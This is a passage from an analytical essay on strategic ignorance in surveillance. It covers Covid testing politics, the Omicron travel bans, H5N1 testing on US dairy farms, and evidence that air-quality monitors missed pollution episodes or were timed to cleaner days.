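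For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists and trainees working in 19 countries and territories. Half said a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, and 48 per cent said the same of a lack of surveillance resources. Respondents also cited fear of punishment or blame (43 per cent), pressure not to report (39 per cent) and fear of economic damage (36 per cent). One had investigated cholera in a tourist town that didn't want to declare an outbreak. Another described provincial officials who blocked a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble.

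In both stories somebody had already investigated, but people higher up did not pass on the findings. The survey sample is small and made up of volunteers. Their job is to find outbreaks, so they would see more concealment than ignorance. Only 11 of the 56 thought that punishing people who fail to report had a high impact in encouraging reports, while 40 thought training did. The figure for punishment was the lowest for any measure in the survey.

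Poverty alone can explain much of the failure to report outbreaks. *Countries with delayed COVID-19 introduction* found that countries that reported their first Covid-19 cases late had limited testing capacity, so many may not have been able to detect the virus in time. Some had also closed their borders early, which may have actually delayed its arrival.

### American testing in the summer of 2020

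The United States had plenty of laboratories, and by the summer of 2020 nobody could hide its epidemic, but the government could still affect how large it looked. Laboratories had to report their results to health authorities, so a White House that wanted a lower count could not easily suppress positive tests, though it could try to have fewer people tested.

On June 20, 2020, President Donald Trump told a rally in Tulsa that he had urged his staff to slow testing down. Aides suggested he had been joking, but when reporters asked him about it three days later, he replied, "I don't kid" (Flaherty and Khan, 2020, *Fauci, other health advisers at odds with President Trump*). That same day, four senior health officials, including Anthony Fauci and Brett Giroir, the official in charge of testing, told Congress that nobody had asked them to slow testing. State and local authorities were responsible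 for most testing in any case.

Testing across the country rose after the rally, from between 400,000 and 500,000 tests a day to roughly 800,000 by late July. The remark is decent evidence that Trump regarded tests as a source of bad news, but it is no evidence that anyone tested less.

Trump's complaint was partly right, since more tests do find more cases. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, can be used to check how much of a rise in cases comes from extra testing. If a country is only finding more of the infections it used to miss, positivity should stay level or fall as testing expands. In the United States it rose from about 5 per cent in mid-June to about 8 per cent in mid-July, because infections were growing faster than testing.

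A clearer attempt to reduce testing came in August. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had been recommending tests for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. On August 24 it changed its website to say that contacts without symptoms "do not necessarily need a test" unless they were vulnerable or a doctor or health official advised one, according to O'Reilly's *Why CDC was right to revise coronavirus testing guidelines*. The Hill's *GOP lawmaker calls asymptomatic testing crucial after CDC revises guidance* reports that the agency did not announce or explain the change.

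Officials had a respectable reason to ration tests that summer. Marco News' *Dr. Anthony Fauci, other top Trump aides acknowledge delays in COVID-19 testing* (2020) reported that Giroir said at a July 31 hearing that not every result could be returned within 48 hours, and that officials acknowledged shortages as well as delays. A result that arrives after a week does little to stop an infected person from spreading the virus. Giving priority to people with symptoms would have made sense on those grounds.

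The internal documents give other reasons for the change. *The Atlas Dogma* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, traces it to Scott Atlas, a radiologist who had joined the White House as an adviser in July. According to one undated memorandum, widespread testing "sets up an unattainable goal that is harming this president." Atlas wrote in another, on August 3, that mass testing was harmful, partly because many positive results did not require any action. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told the subcommittee that "significant people" in the administration had wanted less testing of people exposed to the virus.

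The staff report is a partisan document, and its executive summary is openly hostile to Atlas, but its quotations come from memoranda, emails and interviews with Trump's own officials. They show more than one motive. Atlas believed that infections among the young and healthy mattered little, which would be reason enough to think most tests pointless, without any political motive. On September 16, though, he emailed senior White House officials that "pushing more testing is destructive to opening", since people who tested positive would have to quarantine. That objection is very close to the dairy farmer's reason for not sending in a milk sample. Atlas also proposed making the standard laboratory test less sensitive.

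On September 18 the CDC reversed the change, less than four weeks after the August version took effect. Its new text, *Overview of testing for SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2020), stressed the need to test people without symptoms, including close contacts, because they could spread the virus.

Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the August guidance led to a "dramatic decline" in testing at the end of August and the beginning of September. Atlas also acknowledged in an email of September 16 that testing had decreased. It is uncertain how much of the decline was due to the guidance. National testing had begun to fall in early August, before the guidance changed. The share of tests that came back positive was also falling as the summer wave receded, and fewer sick people means less demand for tests. By October the country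 was running about a million tests a day. California and New York refused to follow the August guidance, so comparing states that adopted it with states that didn't would be a fairer way to judge its effect than using the national total.

Two other checks depend less on who decides to get tested. CDC surveys of blood samples from ten American sites in the spring of 2020 looked for antibodies, which remain after an infection, and suggested 6 to 24 infections for every reported case. Excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year, reached about 299,000 by early October, and the official Covid-19 toll accounted for only two-thirds of them. Both figures show that the case count missed a great deal. But most of the gap between infections and reported cases opened in the spring, when tests were scarce and people with mild symptoms often couldn't get one, months before Atlas arrived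 at the White House.

### Tanzania stops publishing

Tanzania stopped publishing national Covid-19 figures in the spring of 2020, when its count stood at 509 cases and 21 deaths. President John Magufuli had cast doubt on the tests, saying the national laboratory had returned positive results for samples secretly taken from a goat and a papaya. In June he declared the country free of the virus. The government did not resume regular reporting until 2021, after Magufuli's death.

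Tanzania's decision to stop publishing case counts doesn't show whether officials kept counting in private. Magufuli's attack on the laboratory suggests that he also discouraged officials from looking for cases, but he may have sincerely believed that the tests were worthless. Excess deaths are little help here, because Tanzania registered too few of its deaths for a reliable baseline.

In February 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that travellers from Tanzania had tested positive in neighbouring countries and beyond. Testing travellers at a border can show that a country has an outbreak, but it gives only a rough idea of the size. Tedros publicly called on Tanzania's government to start reporting again, but WHO had no way to compel it to do so.

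### South Africa reports Omicron

South Africa followed the Regulations, and other countries responded with travel bans. On November 25, 2021, South Africa's health minister and a team of scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, soon named Omicron, which they had identified by genomic sequencing, or reading the virus's genetic code. They shared the sequences through an international database. In three weeks, governments issued 221 travel policies against South Africa and six of its neighbours, according to a Georgetown University study described in Tourism Update's *Southern Africa hit hardest by Omicron restrictions*. The European Union kept its restrictions until January 2022.

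The bans came too late to keep the variant out. The Netherlands found it in at least two older samples, and at least two dozen countries soon reported cases, according to the Daily Maverick. In a statement quoted by Quartz, South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The country was worse off because it had looked harder, like the hospital that orders more scans.

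The Regulations are meant to limit such losses. Travel restrictions must be no stricter than reasonably available alternatives, and a country that imposes them must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask the country to reconsider, but can do no more. Tedros said that the system "disincentivises countries from alerting others", the South China Morning Post reported in *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*.

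South Africa had identified an earlier variant, Beta, in 2020, and some of the travel bans that followed were still in place when Omicron appeared. Richard Lessells, a member of the team that reported Omicron, told Green that the researchers expected new bans but reported the variant anyway because they saw sharing the information as their job. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* notes that South Africa made its findings public within days of detecting each variant.

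So one penalty did not stop the country from looking, or from reporting what it found a year later. It may have helped that university scientists, who had professional reasons to publish, did much of the sequencing, while most of the economic damage fell on hotels, airlines and their staff. But the researchers also suffered. *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* (Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Lessells and the leader of the Omicron team, describes death threats against scientists and criticism from local communities for having shared the data.

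Some people outside the laboratories drew the opposite lesson. Victoria Fan, a health policy researcher, told Green that poorer countries had little leverage except their information and should bargain with it for fairer treatment. Indonesia had done so in late 2006, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's network. It objected that a company had used earlier samples to make a vaccine that Indonesians would not be able to get. The government knew it had the virus and openly refused to share it. Lessells worried that researchers in other countries might become reluctant to share too.

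There is little sign so far that the Omicron travel bans discouraged countries from sharing sequences, but nobody seems to have measured this properly. *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa* found that the average time between taking a sample in Africa and sharing its sequence fell from 182 days in late 2020 to 50 days in late 2021. However, most of the second period came before the bans, and any sequences from those months that were shared later would raise the average. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* found that the number of sequences submitted worldwide doubled between the Delta and Omicron waves, while the gap between rich and poor countries widened. Fear of bans could have contributed to that gap, but so could a lack of money. South Africa's scientists kept reporting new lineages, including Omicron BA.4 and BA.5 in April 2022.

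A better test would check whether the share of cases sequenced fell further after November 2021 in countries under the bans than in similar countries without them. Even a larger fall wouldn't by itself show that governments had chosen to look less, because the bans also hindered laboratory work. Moodley and colleagues report that a Californian institute couldn't send its partners in Cape Town laboratory materials for studying Omicron. The Daily Maverick reported that many African countries relied on passenger flights to get samples to South Africa for sequencing, so a ban could reduce sequencing even where governments still wanted it done.

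## Bird flu in American dairy herds

In February 2024, dairy farmers in northern Texas noticed that their cows had stopped making milk and worked with veterinarians to find out why. Within two months, researchers identified H5N1 bird flu, a virus nobody had seen spread among cattle. USDA announced the outbreak on March 25, and cooperation broke down almost immediately, according to KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*. Kay Russo, a livestock veterinarian in Colorado, said farmers worried that the government might block their milk sales or have sick cows killed, as it does with poultry.

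Fear of the consequences is one explanation for the change. Another is that testing had become less useful to farmers. In February nobody knew what was wrong with the cows. By the summer the symptoms were well known, most cows recovered with ordinary care, and a laboratory test could only confirm what the farmer already suspected.

### What a positive test brought

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of USDA that deals with livestock disease, imposed the first federal duty to report. Its *Federal Order Requiring Testing for and Reporting of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) required laboratories and state veterinarians to report positive influenza tests in livestock from April 29. It did not require farmers to report. The order also required a negative test before dairy cattle crossed a state line, at first only for lactating cows, but a farmer could avoid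 that test by keeping the herd within one state.

Because the laboratory had to report, a farmer couldn't send in a sample and keep a bad result quiet. In the terms of the worked example, the order removed the option of looking and concealing, at least for anyone who used a laboratory. Farmers could still look and have the result reported, or not look.

After a positive test, Minnesota quarantined all livestock and poultry on the farm and required a permit to move any animal on or off, according to the Minnesota Board of Animal Health's *What dairy farmers need to know about H5N1 testing*. The farm could still sell milk from healthy cows for pasteurization. Infected cattle could not cross a state line until they had waited 30 days and tested negative, according to APHIS's *Federal Order to Assist with Developing a Baseline of Critical Information* (2024). Owners also had to disclose where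 their animals had come from and gone, which could lead investigators to the farms they traded with.

On paper, a farmer with sick cows had something to gain from testing. *Economic Impacts of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (H5N1) on Dairy Farms* (Sambucci, Sumner and Van Fleet, 2025) uses early reports from Californian veterinarians to model a typical infected herd. In the model, the herd sells up to 23 per cent less milk in the worst week, takes about 20 weeks to recover, and loses roughly two weeks of normal output in total. The farmer loses that milk whether or not anybody tests, but could claim compensation only with a confirmed result. According to the Minnesota leaflet, those who don't test "will be guaranteed $0 in financial support".

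In April USDA paid for the laboratory test but not for the veterinarian's visit, the supplies or the shipping. On May 10 it offered farms up to $28,000 each for veterinary bills, biosecurity and the disposal of infected milk, and the same month it announced payments for lost production. By mid-August, when USDA had counted about 190 infected herds, Reuters reported that farmers had signed up 47 herds for financial help, some of them uninfected. So no more than a quarter of the herds known to be infected were signed up. Farms with known infections had already been through the test and its consequences, so fear of a positive result can't explain why they left the money unclaimed. Paperwork or distrust of the government might explain it.

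Compensation also did not address all of farmers' fears. Jamie Jonker of the National Milk Producers Federation told KFF Health News that farmers feared losing their milk buyers if officials listed their farms as affected. Jonker knew of no case where this had happened, but the fear could discourage testing even if it was unfounded.

### What farmers and veterinarians said

Mark Hardesty, the Ohio veterinarian who quoted the adage about fever to Reuters, explained the reasoning: "if we don't test, then we're not positive." Terry Dye, the Colorado farmer who kept quiet about infections at both his dairies, said, "Sometimes it's more convenient to not know." Dye was concealing infections he already knew about, which is different from strategic ignorance, though his remark sounds like it. State officials soon heard about the infections and quarantined the animals.

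Rick Naerebout, the head of the Idaho Dairymen's Association, said in NOTUS's *Mistrust Between Farmers and the Government Is Jeopardizing Bird Flu Response* that farmers recognise bird flu from the symptoms, "but they don't get a confirmation". Where the duty to report begins with a laboratory result, the lack of one is enough to keep a herd out of the federal count. Naerebout thought that most cases nationwide went unreported.

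Delaying a test can have much the same effect as never testing. An Oklahoma dairy suspected an infection in April 2024 but did not submit its stored milk samples until July, and the herd had recovered by the time the result came back.

Reuters' sources also mentioned farmers' doubts about the danger and their distrust of officials, which have little to do with avoiding bad news. NOTUS traced part of the distrust to the Covid-19 pandemic. Farmers with these views might turn down even a free test with no consequences.

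Keith Poulsen, who runs Wisconsin's veterinary diagnostic laboratory, said that farmers there probably wouldn't test even if they suspected the virus, because it was "still cheaper to just go through a herd outbreak, recover, and move on". The laboratory test was free, so most of the expense of testing must have come from what followed a positive result. The farmers may not have thought of themselves as avoiding knowledge, but the restrictions would still have discouraged them from testing.

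Several experts estimated how many infected herds the official counts had missed. Joe Armstrong, a veterinarian at the University of Minnesota, thought the state's true count was three to five times the official nine. Phil Durst of Michigan State University thought Michigan's official count of 27 was too low by at least a third. Both had talked to farmers, but their estimates are informed guesses.

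### Virus in shop-bought milk

Researchers could check the official count without asking farmers' permission by testing milk sold in shops. *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* (Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of this testing. In the first, researchers bought 168 samples of pasteurized milk in 13 states between April 13 and May 3, 2024, choosing different plant codes and expiry dates to avoid testing the same batch twice. They found the virus's genetic material in 61 samples, or 36 per cent, but none contained live virus. In the second, between December 27, 2024, and January 29, 2025, they tested 477 samples from 25 states, including eight samples of raw milk.

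The table groups the samples by the state of the processing plant.

| State | Positive, spring 2024 | Positive, winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 27 of 33 | 0 of 21 |
| Kansas | 12 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Colorado | 5 of 20 | 0 of 23 |
| Michigan | 5 of 16 | 0 of 28 |
| California | 0 of 3 | 33 of 55 |
| All others | 12 of 81 | 0 of 345 |
| Total | 61 of 168 (36%) | 33 of 477 (7%) |

When the shopping began, USDA had reported 29 infected herds, less than 0.1 per cent of the country's roughly 36,000. The 36 per cent figure is a share of cartons, not farms, and a processing plant mixes milk from many farms, so one infected herd can contaminate a great many cartons. Comparing the two percentages therefore does not show that officials were missing more than 99 per cent of infections.

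A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each carton holds milk from n farms picked at random, and a share h of all farms is infected. The share of cartons with at least some infected milk is then

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If each carton contains milk from 50 farms, only 0.9 per cent of farms need to be infected for 36 per cent of cartons to test positive. If each contains milk from 10 farms, the figure is 4.4 per cent. On these made-up values, between 320 and 1,600 herds would have been infected, which is far below 36 per cent of farms but at least 11 times the official count of 29. Each carton would have had to contain milk from more than 500 farms for 29 infected herds to produce that result.

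Infected herds cluster in the same districts and their milk ends up in the same cartons, so a given share of positive cartons can mean more infected farms than the formula implies. Large herds fill more cartons, which has the opposite effect. The samples also weren't drawn at random from the national milk supply, and nearly two-thirds of the positives came from plants in Texas and Kansas. Without those two states, the share of positive samples falls to 18 per cent, close to what the Food and Drug Administration found in its own surveys that spring and summer.

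The test is also very sensitive. *Modeling of H5N1 influenza virus kinetics during dairy cattle infection* estimated that testing pooled milk would probably detect a single infected cow on a farm with 30,000 or more. A positive carton therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many cows were sick, but Tarbuck and colleagues found so much viral material in the spring samples that they think a substantial number were shedding virus.

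Five states whose plants produced milk that tested positive for the virus had reported no infected herds when the sampling began. One was Indiana, which did not report an infected herd until the autumn of 2026. Tankers carry milk across state lines before processing, so the virus in Indiana's cartons may have come from cows in other states.

The spring result is weak evidence of strategic ignorance. Most of the sampling took place before the duty to report began on April 29. The virus had probably been spreading among cattle since late 2023, when no farmer or veterinarian had any reason to test a cow for influenza. Much of the gap therefore arose before anyone had a motive to avoid finding out.

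### A model of the missing outbreaks

In *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle*, Rawson, Morgenstern and colleagues (2025) estimated the undercount without using milk data. They simulated 35,974 herds, starting with five infected cows in one Texas herd in December 2023 and adding nine documented early outbreaks on their actual dates. Infection spread within herds, between herds in the same state, and across state lines when farmers shipped cattle. An infected herd's chance of reporting an outbreak rose with the number and share of sick cows. They fitted the model to the date each state first reported the disease and then ran it 20,000 times.

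The model estimates that about 27 states (plausible range 22 to 32) would have found the virus by early December 2024 if every state had reported outbreaks equally well, but only 16 had. Texas had reported 26 outbreaks, compared with a predicted 322, and Ohio had reported one, compared with about 1,000. Wisconsin had reported none, which happened in only 1.9 per cent of the simulations.

Nearly three-quarters of all reported outbreaks were in California, so in effect the model estimates how many outbreaks other states would have reported if their farmers and officials had behaved like California's. It can't explain why those states reported fewer. Rawson and colleagues also had to assume how likely an outbreak in a herd was to be reported, after asking veterinarians when farmers usually call them in, and they describe this as the study's most important limitation.

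The milk samples support the model in some states but not in others. They are consistent with a large hidden epidemic in Texas. In Ohio, however, two of 18 cartons tested positive in the spring and none of 25 in the winter, which is hard to reconcile with a thousand outbreaks.

Wisconsin is a better check because the state later tested for the virus. Since May 2025 it has sampled milk monthly at nearly all licensed dairy farms, according to Wisconsin DATCP, the state's agriculture department, and it has found one infected herd, in December 2025. An earlier wave could have passed before the testing began, but all 12 cartons from Wisconsin plants in the winter of 2024–25 also tested negative. There was probably very little to find in Wisconsin. Its lack of reported outbreaks had looked like a clear case of avoidance because Poulsen had expected the state's farmers not to test and the model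 had estimated hundreds of outbreaks there.

### Taking the decision away from the farm

USDA first tried to encourage testing by offering farmers free weekly tests of their milk in the summer of 2024. Twenty-four herds had joined by August, out of about 24,000 farms that sell milk, and only 75 had joined by January 2025.

Axios' *Health officials pitch anonymous bird flu testing* reported in July 2024 that Ashish Jha, a former White House Covid-19 coordinator, had proposed that universities test the herds and pass the results to USDA without the farms' names. Anonymity would have removed most of the farmers' reason for refusing tests, but officials wouldn't have known which farm had an infection and so couldn't have acted on it at its source.

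On July 22, after a series of outbreaks, Colorado required every dairy farm to test its bulk milk each week. By mid-August the tests had found ten infected herds, and the state's total was 63.

The federal order of December 6 and the National Milk Testing Strategy, which began with it, extended this approach to the country. USDA (2024) and APHIS describe a sequence that starts a long way from the farmer:

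1. Officials sample the silos at a processing plant, where milk from many farms is already mixed. No farmer has to do anything, and the plant can't refuse.
2. If a silo tests positive, the state looks for the source by testing milk from individual farms. A farmer must hand over a sample on request.
3. When a test confirms an infected herd, the state restricts its movements and traces its contacts. Herds with links to it must be tested too.
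4. Once a state appears to be clear, officials keep sampling but do so less often as clean results build up.

A positive test on a milk silo shows that the virus is somewhere in the supply but not where, so APHIS doesn't class a state as affected on a silo result alone. A farm test identifies the herd, but testing every farm costs more, and a farmer might resist without evidence of a problem. A positive silo result gives officials a reason to request farm tests.

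In the worked example's terms, the order raised the chance of independent detection. A farmer who says nothing about sick cows can now expect a routine sample to find the virus, perhaps within weeks, but can still put off calling a veterinarian until then. The order covers only milk headed for pasteurization, so farms that sell all their milk raw can still decline testing, like those that refused NPR's request.

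### What the testing has found

Compulsory testing produced only a small surge in newly discovered infected herds, whereas it should have produced a large one if farmers had been hiding a large epidemic. USDA reported 701 infected herds between May 4 and December 8, 2024, or about 22 a week, according to the figures in Tarbuck and colleagues. In the next seven weeks it reported 218, or about 29 a week. New reports then dropped sharply, averaging only two or three a week, and the total was 1,088 by early March 2026.

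Tarbuck and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in detection to the federal orders. In their winter samples, they found the virus only in milk from California, where officials were also reporting most of the infected herds, so the milk results were now consistent with the official count.

The timing makes it difficult to credit the December order with this match. The first national round of silo tests was due in the week of December 16, and the researchers began buying their winter samples on December 27. California had been finding infected herds since August 30, and by the end of the year about 70 per cent of its commercial herds had caught the virus, as Sambucci and colleagues report. California's own efforts, the April order and the many visibly sick cows must account for most of the match. The December order also can't explain why the virus had disappeared from milk in Texas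 and Kansas by then. Tarbuck and colleagues acknowledge that immunity in recovered herds may have contributed to the disappearance.

Colorado's ten herds are better evidence that compulsory testing finds infections farmers haven't reported, but they don't show what the farmers knew. Some may have known and kept quiet, and others may have had cows with no obvious symptoms.

Milk testing can find infections that even a willing farmer would miss. It identified two more jumps of the virus from wild birds to cattle, both involving a strain called D1.1. *A longitudinal study of influenza A viral detection* notes that D1.1 reportedly makes cows less ill, so a system that relies on farmers noticing sick animals would be slower to detect it.

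The clearest gain is that a report of no cases is now evidence that the virus is absent. In the meningitis data, a zero could have come from a country with no cases or from one that had stopped looking for them. Massachusetts tests bulk milk from all its dairy farms every month, and *Establishing Methods to Monitor Influenza (A)H5N1 Virus in Dairy Cattle Milk* reports that every sample was negative. The undated *Letter of appreciation for USDA's continued partnership* from NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments, counts 46 states doing this kind of surveillance, 34 of them officially unaffected.

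Being classed as an unaffected state has also become worth money. In the spring of 2026 APHIS stopped requiring tests before milking cows left an unaffected state, and a state keeps that status only if it continues testing. But the departments complained in their letter that some unaffected states were still testing as often as affected ones, which was costly for everyone involved.

### Washington, autumn 2026

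The virus returned in force in October 2026. Washington State had run more than 7,000 surveillance tests in two years, all negative, before it confirmed infections at two farms in Yakima County on October 8, according to a state announcement reprinted in Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). APHIS said the herds were found because cows were showing symptoms. By November 5 the state had 43 infected herds, out of perhaps 60 in the two affected counties, by the estimate of the livestock-disease newsletter Hogvet51 (2026) in *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review*. A dairy worker there also died. An outbreak this fast can infect most of a district's herds between monthly samples.

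Genetic evidence suggests that the virus arrived with cattle from Idaho. The relaxed testing rule is probably not to blame, because Idaho had reported infected herds as recently as early September and so probably did not count as unaffected. Hogvet51 suspects that the virus was circulating unnoticed in large Idaho herds, and that tests before shipment miss some infected animals that look healthy. By November 10, the national count had reached 1,232 herds in 22 states. State officials have asked USDA to prioritise an emergency vaccination plan for cows.

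Washington's first cases were found in visibly ill cows, while routine monitoring found a later one in Grant County (Martin, 2026, *Washington Reports New H5N1 Dairy Herd Case*). A farmer who expects the next milk sample to reveal the virus has little to gain by waiting, so monitoring may have made it easier to come forward. But by 2026 compensation had also been available for two years, and farmers had seen that a positive test did not mean slaughtering the herd. Researchers could separate these explanations by using the staggered start of the testing strategy, which reached six states in its first round and Wisconsin only in May 2025. If the threat of detection matters, farmers in the early states should have begun calling veterinarians sooner after their cows fell ill than farmers in states that had not yet joined.

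## Air and water monitors run by those they can embarrass

Unlike the compulsory milk tests, American rules on air and drinking water leave most sampling to the bodies that would suffer from a bad result. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants such as fine particles and ozone, and the states measure whether their own counties meet them. Water utilities test their own water.

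A bad result can be expensive. If a county's air fails a standard, EPA declares it a "nonattainment" area and the state must write a plan to clean it up. New factories there must use the technology with the lowest achievable emissions, whatever it costs. If the county keeps failing, federal sanctions can block almost any highway project.

These rules cover routine compliance readings, which differ from one-off incidents. A monitor may take a reading every day for years, and compliance depends on an average or some other summary of them. Agencies can often forecast a smoggy day, but hardly anyone can forecast an accident and arrange not to be looking when it happens. Incident reporting is similar in that a party with a duty to monitor can still choose when, where and how much to look. Whether it gains from those choices depends largely on how the rule treats missing data.

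### Switching off the monitor

Monitors break down and need cleaning, so EPA doesn't expect a complete record. A monitor typically has to deliver 75 per cent of its required samples each quarter. EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was the same on those days as on the others.

Suppose that in a 90-day quarter the air holds 13 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 80 days and 35 on the other ten. The average is 15.4, just above the annual limit of 15 in force for most of the period these studies cover. If the monitor is off for three of the ten bad days, the recorded average falls to 14.8. If every quarter followed this pattern, the county would meet the annual standard. The rule allowed up to 22 missed days a quarter.

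Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stop when the air is about to get worse. They began with a suspicious case in New Jersey. In September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days in an act of political revenge. A fine-particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing from September 6 to 18, its longest gap in a decade. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so anyone who switched the monitor off because of the traffic must have known about the plan in advance.

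The study tests whether the same monitor tended to miss bad days in general, but it doesn't settle what happened that month. Local agencies issue public alerts when they expect pollution to reach unhealthy levels, so an agency that wanted to avoid bad readings would have its monitor miss more days around alerts.

The Jersey City monitor normally recorded data on 88 per cent of days, but that share fell by 28.6 percentage points on the day of an alert and the day before. There were only 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, so this amounts to about six more missing alert days than usual. Over the whole week around an alert, the share fell by 10.1 points. Mu and colleagues moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and a drop that large occurred by chance in 1.4 per cent of the trials.

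They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. At about 159 of them (11.7 per cent), sampling changed around alerts by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in 20. Chance alone would produce about 68 such monitors, and the excess came from monitors that sampled less. About 71 remain after a stricter correction for running so many tests. The other monitors showed no dip on average, so most agencies do not seem to be cutting sampling around alerts.

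The suspicious monitors cluster in certain places. In Phoenix, 23 of the 86 monitors tested were suspicious, compared with one of 29 in Chicago. The share was also 6.6 percentage points higher in counties that had been in nonattainment, where agencies had the most to lose from another bad reading.

Several innocent explanations fit badly:

- Weather. Mu and colleagues trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict missing days from temperature, wind, rain and similar data. None did better than always guessing that the monitor was working.
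- Overload. Fine-particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and more than 99 per cent of daily readings were below 100.
- Failed quality checks. When a monitor fails a fortnightly check, the agency has to discard everything since the last one it passed. That would leave a long gap rather than a short dip around an alert.

Maintenance is harder to rule out. Two EPA specialists who saw the results suggested that agencies might take monitors offline to prepare them for expected high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance, if it happened, made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared for. That is a fair criticism of the timing, but it offers little evidence of motive. An agency that began a repair two days before forecast smog and finished late would leave the same gap as one that didn't want the reading. Agencies in nonattainment counties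 may also maintain their monitors more carefully. Maintenance logs could show whether the work was already due, but the study relies on sampling records and has no testimony from the people who ran the monitors.

If the shutdowns were deliberate, they were strategic ignorance in the strict sense. Whatever the reason, the gaps made the air look cleaner than it was. Mu and colleagues used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate fine-particle levels for 39 per cent of the missing days. At the suspicious monitors, they estimated that levels exceeded 15 micrograms on about 23 per cent of those days and the daily limit of 35 on 2.7 per cent.

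The study puts the health cost at about $67 million a year for each suspicious monitor, but this figure is much less reliable than the rest of its findings. Each additional recorded day above the daily limit is correlated with a 9.6-percentage-point increase in a county's chance of nonattainment. The calculation treats that correlation as causal, then multiplies it by separate estimates of how much nonattainment cleans the air and how many deaths cleaner air prevents.

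EPA has dealt with missing data more strictly in its Acid Rain Program, where power plants measure their own sulphur dioxide continuously. If a plant's monitor captures less than 90 per cent of hours, EPA fills the gaps with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours. In the worked example's terms, this is a penalty for not looking, and compliance has been nearly perfect. Mu and colleagues suggest a milder version for outdoor air, in which regulators estimate missing values from nearby monitors and investigate if the estimates look bad. But more than 60 per cent of the gaps had no working monitor close enough, so this would leave many shutdowns unchecked.

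### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many particle monitors are scheduled to run only on certain days. The older kind collects particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to analyse. EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost $41,000 a year if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day, and it has let hundreds of sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes the sampling dates before the year begins, so anyone can look them up.

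In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou, who also worked on the shutdown study, compared particle pollution on monitored days and the other five days. The data came from a NASA satellite that measures particles in the air over the United States at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not ground monitors are running. They covered the areas around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

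Few innocent explanations can produce a six-day cycle. Weather doesn't follow one, and weekly patterns can't explain it because six-day monitoring falls equally often on each day of the week. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to time their pollution, either around sites that sampled every day or around more than 800 monitors for toxic pollutants that mostly followed the six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. Around six-day sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent before the closure and disappeared afterwards.

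The gap also depended on what was at stake. It exceeded 7 per cent when the county's average for the previous month was above the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when the air had recently been clean. This pattern resembles the higher snowfall reports at weekends, and it makes a quirk of the satellite an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a pollution alert, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. But the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts Zou studied, and an alert reduces traffic by just a few per cent. Factories must have contributed if the gap is as widespread as it appears. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and so can easily move work to another day. Zou doubts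 that factories would coordinate this alone, since local agencies have the previous month's readings and factories rarely do. That is plausible, but Zou has no direct evidence of an official asking a plant to slow down.

The monitor correctly records the air on the days EPA chose, but the air on those days is unusually clean. Since nobody avoids a measurement, the case is closer to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which cut their emissions during official tests, than to the farmer who doesn't send in a milk sample. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the others, so people nearby had been getting slightly cleaner air one day in six.

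More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at such sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to arrange because technicians and laboratories need notice, and a local agency given notice could pass it on. Continuous monitoring would leave no unwatched days to pollute on, but an agency could still switch the instrument off, and every monitor that Mu and colleagues tested was already supposed to sample daily.

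### Taking more samples to pass

Drinking-water rules gave utilities a reason to take more samples. Utilities test for coliforms, mostly harmless bacteria that can indicate that sewage or soil has got into the pipes. Until March 2016, the federal limit depended on how many samples a utility took in a month (J. J. Keller, 2024). Up to 5.0 per cent could be positive if the utility took 40 or more, but only one could be positive if it took fewer.

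| Samples in the month | Positive | Share positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 6.7% | Violation |
| 40 | 2 | 5.0% | Pass |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | Violation |
| 60 | 3 | 5.0% | Pass |

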